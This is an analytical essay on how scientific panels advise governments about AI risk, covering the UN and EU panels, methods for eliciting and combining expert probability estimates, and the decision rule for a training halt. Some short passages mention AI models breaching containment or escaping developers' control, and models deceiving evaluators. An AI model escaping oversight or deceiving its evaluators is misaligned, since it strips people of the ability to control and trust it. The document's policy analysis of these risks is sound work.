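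Government approval of the summary is also slow, and it gives governments a chance to remove what embarrasses them. In 2014, governments cut several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the climate panel's summary on mitigation, though the figures remained in the longer report. Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes this summary as the climate panel's sharpest problem of independence. With AI, a state that is home to a leading developer could block a sentence about that developer's models until the models were obsolete.

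The AI bodies have mostly left the text to experts. The chair of the first edition of the International AI Safety Report had the final say on its wording. National representatives commented on drafts, and those who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view. The experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content, and national representatives gave only technical feedback. The UN panel's findings do not need UN approval. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and that richer states strongly opposed it.

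The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise before the UN settled the matter. Experts would draft the annual report, and an advisory council would review it and could add dissenting footnotes. The council would approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, so in a council of 30, blocking the report would take 11 members rather than one. But the council could also amend the wording by a two-thirds vote, which would let a political majority rewrite a scientific finding. For AI, it seems better to let governments attach their objections without changing the experts' words, so that readers can see both.

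Bodies inside government have no such separation. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce. Their scientists can reach decision-makers quickly, but politicians can influence what they study and publish. For instance, the White House directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The directive does not make the findings wrong, but a reader comparing risks across all developers would need to know who chose the subject.

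### What confidential evidence the panel can see

Companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it gives the panel no power to demand documents. Tucker and colleagues see the result in the preliminary report, where the panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet bases its claims about capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. For a panel that can only read what companies publish, labelling such evidence clearly may be the best option.

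The British and American institutes have dealt with the problem mainly through voluntary agreements with developers that let them test models, in some cases before release. Their staff can handle trade secrets and classified information. In return, developers have some influence over the terms of access. The public may never see the full results.

The EU panel has a formal route to company documents, but it is narrow:

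1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, a panel member who leads a particular task, and up to two contributors.
2. The rapporteur wins the support of at least a third of the panel, which is 20 members if all 60 places are filled.
3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the information.
4. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses.
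5. If the office agrees, the Commission can send the request to the company. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the reply, and only for a limited time.

The last restriction protects trade secrets and makes leaks less likely, but most of the panel might have to vote on a warning without seeing the documents behind it. A mandate could reduce this problem by requiring the rapporteur to summarize the documents for the other members, with the commercial details removed.

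One of the main questions about a halt is whether a rival state's armed forces would continue a forbidden training run. Answering it requires secret information from intelligence agencies, and the UN panel is not allowed to consider military AI. A government that relied on the panel alone would therefore get no answer.

### How often the panel reports

According to Oweke, the climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment and the equivalent body for biodiversity about three, and both use the time to check drafts extensively. AI models change too quickly for intervals that long. The International AI Safety Report has appeared roughly once a year, with an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

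The UN panel has to report in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of states. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report less than four months later. In that time its forty members, who meet mostly online, covered seven domains, from the economy to child safety. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027. The fixed date guarantees the panel an audience, but the members must publish even if they haven't finished their arguments.

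The UN panel may issue thematic briefs on urgent matters whenever it thinks them necessary. It released its brief on the Hugging Face incident in September, within months of the event, as an advance unedited version. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. This is a reasonable trade-off for speed if readers know about it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar mix of twice-yearly working group reports and special reports on timely topics, which the groups would first release as drafts.

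A government that might have to order a halt would benefit from both scheduled and event-triggered reports. The panel could report yearly on the general state of knowledge. Its mandate could also list events, such as a serious loss-of-control incident, after which it must produce a short assessment within perhaps three weeks. If the mandate doesn't specify these events, the panel might spend those weeks debating whether the incident was important enough to assess.

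### Whether the panel can force a response

The UN panel has no power over governments, so it depends on persuasion. Its co-chairs can discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which is not a regulator either. The International AI Safety Report also depends on persuasion, since no one is obliged to reply to it.

The EU panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to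 train it. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures from the company, including restrictions in the most serious cases.

An alert needs a majority of the panel, or 31 of 60 votes. Twenty members could therefore request a company's documents but could not issue an alert. The Commission justified the higher threshold by the effect an alert could have on a company, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* had also recommended a simple majority. Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to process it, and the office can ask for more information before that period starts. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain that decision, although it must explain a refusal to request documents.

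The panel does not seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. It does report that the panel had a less formal influence, contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, and what they had changed as a result. Since the office was already investigating, an alert might have added little.

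Requiring the government to reply to the panel's warnings is a better compromise than having a warning trigger a halt automatically. An automatic halt would be technocracy, because the panel would set the acceptable risk. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to give Parliament a response to its climate advisers' progress reports. An AI panel could have the same right to a reply, with a deadline of days for urgent warnings. Ministers could still reject the advice, but they would have to give reasons that voters could judge.

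### Signs of a badly drawn mandate

The clearest sign of a poorly written mandate is a question that expertise alone cannot answer. If a government asks its panel whether AI is safe enough, the members will have to choose an acceptable level of risk themselves or reply with generalities. They could give a much more useful answer if asked to estimate, by a given date, how a six-month halt on training runs above a stated size would change the chance of a particular harm.

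Another is the lack of procedural rules. According to Oweke, the UN resolution is vague because governments could not agree on detailed principles. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, all member states meet to set the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and report preparation. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules while administering them. Tucker and colleagues think the effect is already visible in the preliminary report, which includes the statement that "no member endorses every point" but presents a broad consensus without explaining how the panel dealt with disagreement. A minister cannot tell from this whether one member or nineteen objected to a finding. The report also gives no reason why frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive so much attention, so Tucker and colleagues cannot tell whether the panel judged these topics most important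 or simply has prominent members who study them.

Disclosure of interests is not enough, though drafters often treat it as if it were. The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, and the panel names its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues examined the preliminary report and did not find the amounts or conditions of the funding, or the members' individual declarations. They recommend a standing committee that can make members withdraw from a topic. One of these colleagues, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

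It also matters who runs the panel's office. Oweke reports that states did not want the UN's digital technology office to provide the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. That office now coordinates the secretariat. In the EU, the AI Office helps run the secretariat of the panel that is supposed to alert it to danger. The regulation provides for paying members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. None of this proves interference, but an adviser should not need a regulator's money or staff to warn it about something it has missed.

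Finally, a panel may have duties that it lacks the power to carry out. The United Nations describes its panel as an "early-warning system", but the panel has no right to see unreleased models, where the earliest warnings would probably appear. In 2026, Finland and Norway led a proposal, supported by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, which would face the same problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU backs the idea and that the US government opposes international regulation. Without American cooperation, the new body would have to monitor many of the most capable models from outside.

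## Collecting and reporting expert judgement

Even a well-run panel will face trans-scientific questions, such as how likely people are to lose control of next year's models. A government can get only informed opinion on these questions. The quality of that opinion depends on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the replies.

The organisers first have to write a question that every expert will read the same way. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague. They would do better to ask for the probability that AI directly causes more than a million deaths before the end of 2030 if governments add no new restrictions. This wording specifies the harm, the date and the policy that the expert should assume.

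### Four ways to ask experts

The simplest method is an open survey. The organisers list people who know the field, usually researchers who have recently published in it, and send them all the same questionnaire. With many respondents, one famous scientist cannot dominate the result. The organisers can also measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. This matters for AI because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings have produced substantially different answers. However, respondents never see each other's reasons, and few surveys check how much respondents know about each question.

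In a Delphi study, experts answer privately and explain their answers. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, invite them to revise their answers, and usually repeat this at least once. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior people and the pressure to conform, and the written reasons help experts notice when they have understood a term differently from one another. Some may still move towards the middle to avoid standing out, so convergence is weak evidence that the group is right.

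Neither method tests whether an expert's probabilities deserve trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one that does:

1. The analyst asks each expert some test questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not.
2. For each quantity, the expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5 per cent of the time and above the high figure 5 per cent of the time.
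3. The analyst scores calibration, meaning how well the true values match those percentages. Over 20 questions, about 18 true values should lie between the low and high figures. An expert with only 11 there is overconfident.
4. The analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are, since an expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong but no help.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight in the combined answer. An expert with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero.

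Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions, which controls for overconfidence and unearned reputations. For AI, the test questions might cover benchmark scores or computing costs over the next few months. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than others at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so the weights could give some answers unjustified authority.

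In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities that many real events will happen by fixed dates, and the organisers score the forecasts when the dates arrive. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Over many questions, this scoring rewards honest probabilities and identifies "superforecasters", people with outstanding records.

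Some forecasts about AI can be scored against what happens. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026. A forecast of human extinction can't be scored in this way, because nobody would be left to do so if it came true.

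### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They recruited experts through direct invitations, participants' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. To qualify, experts needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk.

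The study covered 24 subdomains of risk, from privacy to weapons. They came from an earlier review in which Peter Slattery, a member of the study's core team, and colleagues examined 1,725 risks in 74 frameworks. Experts rated only the subdomains they knew, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163. For each subdomain they rated, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm included 1 to 99 casualties, and severe harm included up to a million deaths. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

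Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
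|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5 per cent.

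A financial loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, so the 21.5 per cent is not the probability of a million deaths. The 18 probabilities can't be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, especially about their own subject. About 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. The 10 per cent level is only a reference point, and small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

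The study's most important limit for a decision on a halt is that it did not test particular policies. It described "pragmatic mitigations" so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different measures. A government can infer from the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent that experts think the risk can be reduced, but it cannot infer whether a halt would reduce it.

The experts also rated who should deal with each risk, and gave most responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, so these ratings have less authority than the estimates of harm. They write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and they call for urgent action. That call may well be right, but it depends on a limit for tolerable risk, which the experts were not asked to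 set.

### Other recent surveys and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives much lower probabilities, but for a much larger disaster. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1 and 10 per cent.

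Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they define catastrophe, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and the Delphi threshold was a million deaths. The institute also asked about a single AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. If such an event happens, experts see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 per cent by then. That is close to the Delphi figures for single risks, even though the institute's event could involve as few as 50 deaths, so the Delphi experts still seem to have been more pessimistic.

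The wording of a forecast also determines which events count towards it. The institute's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models had already been released.

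Other surveys measure policy preferences or tolerance for risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A minister should read that as a policy preference, which depends on both how great the researchers think the danger is and how much danger they think is worth accepting.

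The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) handled this better by asking 111 national security experts both how large they think the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is and how much risk they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. A majority put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. These experts know a good deal about what rivals might do, but their tolerance for risk deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

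### Combining different estimates

Saeri and colleagues report means, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The two can differ greatly when experts disagree widely. If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent, the mean is 15.2 per cent and the median, the middle answer, is 5 per cent.

A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.25 and 1. The analyst then multiplies the odds together and takes the fifth root, which is about 0.042. Dividing this by 1.042 converts it back to a probability, 4.0 per cent.

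The next table shows how each rule responds when one expert changes an answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | Highest rises from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 2.6% | 6.1% |

The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of the world, so that one alarming answer out of five deserves a fifth of the weight. However, it barely changes when an expert's answer moves from a small risk to a tiny one. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference, which is useful if the experts hold different pieces of evidence, but a single answer of exactly zero makes the combined figure zero. The median protects against careless or strategic answers at either end, but it also ignores a well-informed outlier.

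If a regulator had set a limit of 10 per cent for this catastrophe, the risk would be unacceptable under the mean and acceptable under the other two rules. An official who had already seen the answers could choose the rule that gave the verdict they wanted. The organisers should therefore choose the rule before they collect the answers, and publish the individual estimates or at least their spread.

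Real surveys show similar gaps between the median and the mean. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so newspapers could have accurately reported either figure.

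An average may not be useful when experts split into two groups. The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. About 46 per cent expected only a few actors to keep that ability, 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and few chose anything in between. A government that planned for the average would prepare for an outcome that hardly any of the experts expected.

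### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can affect the result more than the choice of averaging rule. The 2026 paper on public views also reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent, ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Attendees were probably unusually worried, but the slightly different question and the advances in AI during the two years between the surveys may also explain part of the gap.

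Self-selection can also affect surveys of professionals. The organisers of the 2023 survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. If sceptics often refuse for that reason, the results will overstate concern in the field.

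O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this by asking researchers to name, in their own words, their greatest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. The answers show that researchers have many other worries, but someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance could still name misinformation as their greatest worry. The 3 per cent also excludes worries about alignment and control, which were counted separately and made up another 4 per cent. The answers were collected in mid-2024, so they are weak evidence of current opinion, and the 4,260 usable responses came from about 4 per cent of the people invited.

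Technical knowledge may not be the most relevant kind of expertise. Fisher and Severini trace disagreements about AGI to assumptions about history and technological change, and they want expertise defined more broadly. They mention that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". A panel asked about halting AI development might also include historians of technology and people who have negotiated arms treaties.

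A good forecasting record is some reason to trust an expert's judgement. Epoch AI found that one group of forecasters' median forecasts for 2025 were largely accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on the benchmarks is a reason to listen to them about the speed of progress, but it does not test their views on its consequences.

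Experts who have built careers on warning about the danger have a conflict of interest, as company employees do, and funders can have one too. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence over the analysis. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, supported the survey of national security experts. Organisers should disclose such links and report company employees' answers separately, so that readers can see whether the conflict of interest seems to affect those answers.

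### Wording uncertain findings

Experts often describe a risk in words that readers can take to mean very different probabilities. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One official might take that to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent.

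The climate panel deals with this problem by defining its words for likelihood with numbers. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 per cent. The panel states its confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An AI panel could copy this system, but it should always print the number beside the word. A 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI would count as "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring, but it is 500 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

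An estimate is also incomplete without its time period. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half. She objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. They are opinions, but a vague phrase would express the same opinion in a form that is harder to challenge.

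A panel of the five invented experts might write: "Our estimates of the probability by 2035 range from 0.1 to 50 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. Our confidence is low because nobody has observed a comparable event."

### Why experts disagree

A range of estimates is more useful if the panel can explain why its members disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreements about AI risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast up to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted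 arguments and had no reservations about 196.

On existential risk, 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements concerned forecasts. Definitions and values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companionship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

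Podcast guests are not a representative panel, and people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by having the models infer missing premises. They also point to an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months and likewise traced their differences mainly to causal models and forecasts. Values would probably matter more if the question were whether to halt AI development, since people would then have to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of halting.

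A panel can use the same approach on its own disagreements. If the member who says 50 per cent expects AI to improve suddenly and the member who says 1 per cent expects gradual progress, the panel can report that difference and say what evidence over the next year would count against each view. The government then knows what to watch for, even if neither member changes their mind.

### What a minister can conclude from a divided panel

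Panels are often under pressure to agree on a text. The five experts could all sign a statement that the risk is "real but uncertain", but the minister would learn almost nothing from it. The case for consensus is that opponents of regulation can use public disagreement as an excuse for delay, and that one member with an eccentric view may seem to carry as much weight as nineteen colleagues. Publishing how many members hold each view, with their reasons, prevents this false balance and makes disagreement less useful as an excuse for delay.

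Panels can still report agreement where they find it. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on vulnerability and responsibility as at least 90 per cent of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. Because the test was numerical, nobody had to negotiate wording. Experts met it in 81 per cent of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent of those where the median was "moderately vulnerable".

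A minister who receives estimates from 0.1 to 50 per cent should first compare the whole range with the limit that the legislature has set. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, even the lowest estimate is ten times the limit, and the disagreement does not affect whether the risk is acceptable. If the limit is 10 per cent, two of the five estimates are above it and three below, so whether the risk is acceptable depends on which experts are right. A vote of three to two would not settle that, particularly if the three trained in the same laboratory or rely on the same argument.

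The experts' disagreement does not show that the risk is small, or that the truth lies near the middle of their answers. To learn whether a six-month halt would help, the minister has to ask each expert how much it would change their figure, because the five estimates do not show this. The expert who says 50 per cent might think a halt would make no difference, and the one who says 1 per cent might think it would halve the risk.

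## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

A minister who has asked each expert how much a halt would change the risk still has to decide whether the answers are good enough to act on. More research might narrow the estimates, but it will not make them certain. The minister could mistakenly halt AI development that would not have led to a catastrophe, or allow development that does lead to one. How much evidence the minister should demand depends largely on how bad each mistake would be.

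### Inductive risk and value-free advice

Scientists also have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough whenever they accept a hypothesis, because nobody can verify one completely. As the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A researcher should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

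One reply is that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the example of a batch of polio vaccine that has passed its tests. The probability that it contains no active virus might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly, whereas both could use a probability.

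Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. One difficulty is that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them.

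The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, agrees with Rudner that estimates of uncertainty only push the value judgement back a level. She adds that scientists make such judgements long before they have a result to report. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

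People who evaluate AI models face similar choices. An evaluator reading a thousand conversations must decide whether each false statement by the model was deception or an error, and the rate of deception she reports depends on how she treats the doubtful cases.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by hedging their claims until hardly anyone could dispute them. A hedged claim does not always need a probability. In 2025, for instance, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. People with very different values can accept that such a possibility has not been ruled out. Betz's main example is the careful wording of uncertainty by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In reply, *The example of the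 IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to translate its findings into terms policymakers can use, and that value judgements enter at that point. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also concludes that scientific advisers cannot avoid such judgements in practice.

Hedging can also leave a minister with a claim too vague to be much use. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises. The evaluator could count the doubtful conversations both ways and report both rates, so that the minister can see whether the decision depends on the evaluator's judgement. She could not do this for every small choice in a long study, so some value judgements will remain hidden. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, seems right that the argument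 is a powerful criticism of value-free science but not a complete refutation.

### The break-even rule

If scientists can supply a probability, simple arithmetic shows how high it must be to justify a measure. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, and *L* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is *p* × *L*. A measure that removes a share *r* of the risk reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*. If the measure costs *C*, it pays when

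*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *p\** = *C*/(*rL*). This is a simple case of what Jeffrey called the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the best expected result.

Suppose a six-month halt would cost $100 billion and remove a fifth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Then *p\** is $100 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 5 per cent. At that probability, the two options have the same expected loss, as the table shows. If a catastrophe is coming, a halt costs $0.1 trillion and still leaves a four-fifths chance of losing $10 trillion.

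| | Expected loss if a catastrophe is coming | Expected loss if none is coming | Average when *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | $8.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| No halt | $10 trillion | $0 | $0.5 trillion |

If the halt removed only a fiftieth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 50 per cent. If it removed less than a hundredth, the halt would not be worthwhile even if the catastrophe were certain. People argue mostly about *p*, but even if they agreed that the danger was grave, there might be no case for a particular halt if rival states would ignore it or companies would spend the six months preparing larger training runs.

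Safety researchers and forecasters can estimate *p*, and diplomats and economists can help them estimate *r*. Economists can also work out the lost income in *C* and the physical damage in *L*. How much a death counts, whether a death abroad counts as much as one at home, and how bad it would be to lose democratic government are political questions.

The political inputs can change whether a halt is justified, even when the scientists' estimates stay the same. In the earlier example in which diplomats saw an even chance that rivals would comply, a halt cut the risk from 2 to 1.4 per cent, so *r* was 0.3. With the costs above, the break-even probability is 3.3 per cent, so a 2 per cent risk does not justify the halt. If legislators decided that the catastrophe was twice as bad, the break-even probability would fall to 1.7 per cent, and the same 2 per cent risk would justify the halt.

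### Where the rule fails

The rule requires some estimate of *p*. Jeffrey reported that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for one. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax criterion for such cases, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table the worst result is $8.1 trillion with a halt and $10 trillion without one, so under minimax the government should halt even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Jeffrey thought such extreme caution was sometimes wise, but said nobody had worked out when. If the worst result of a halt is instead that a reckless rival takes the lead and causes an even larger disaster, then under minimax the government should carry on.

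Officials often do not need a precise probability. They may disagree about whether *p* is 10 or 40 per cent but still agree that it is above 5 per cent, which is all the rule requires.

Some losses have no price, but Jeffrey pointed out that the Bayes criterion needs only the ratios between losses. In the example, the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the halt. Legislators can debate whether that ratio is too low without putting a dollar value on a life. Someone who believes that no economic gain could justify exposing people to death without their consent will still object, because that person rejects the comparison itself.

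The rule is least reliable for the worst outcomes. If human extinction counted as a loss of $10,000 trillion, the same halt would be worth its cost at a probability of 1 in 20,000. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. As the assumed loss grows, the break-even probability approaches zero, until almost any measure seems justified. The rule also assumes the choice is to act now or never, although waiting for more evidence can be valuable.

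### The evidence dilemma

A government would like a better estimate of *p* before it spends $100 billion, but the estimate may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also uses the term in its preliminary report, warning that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it. The panel says less about the harm of acting early, so its version is easier to read as a call for immediate action. Guterres seems to have read it that way. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the launch, according to UN News.

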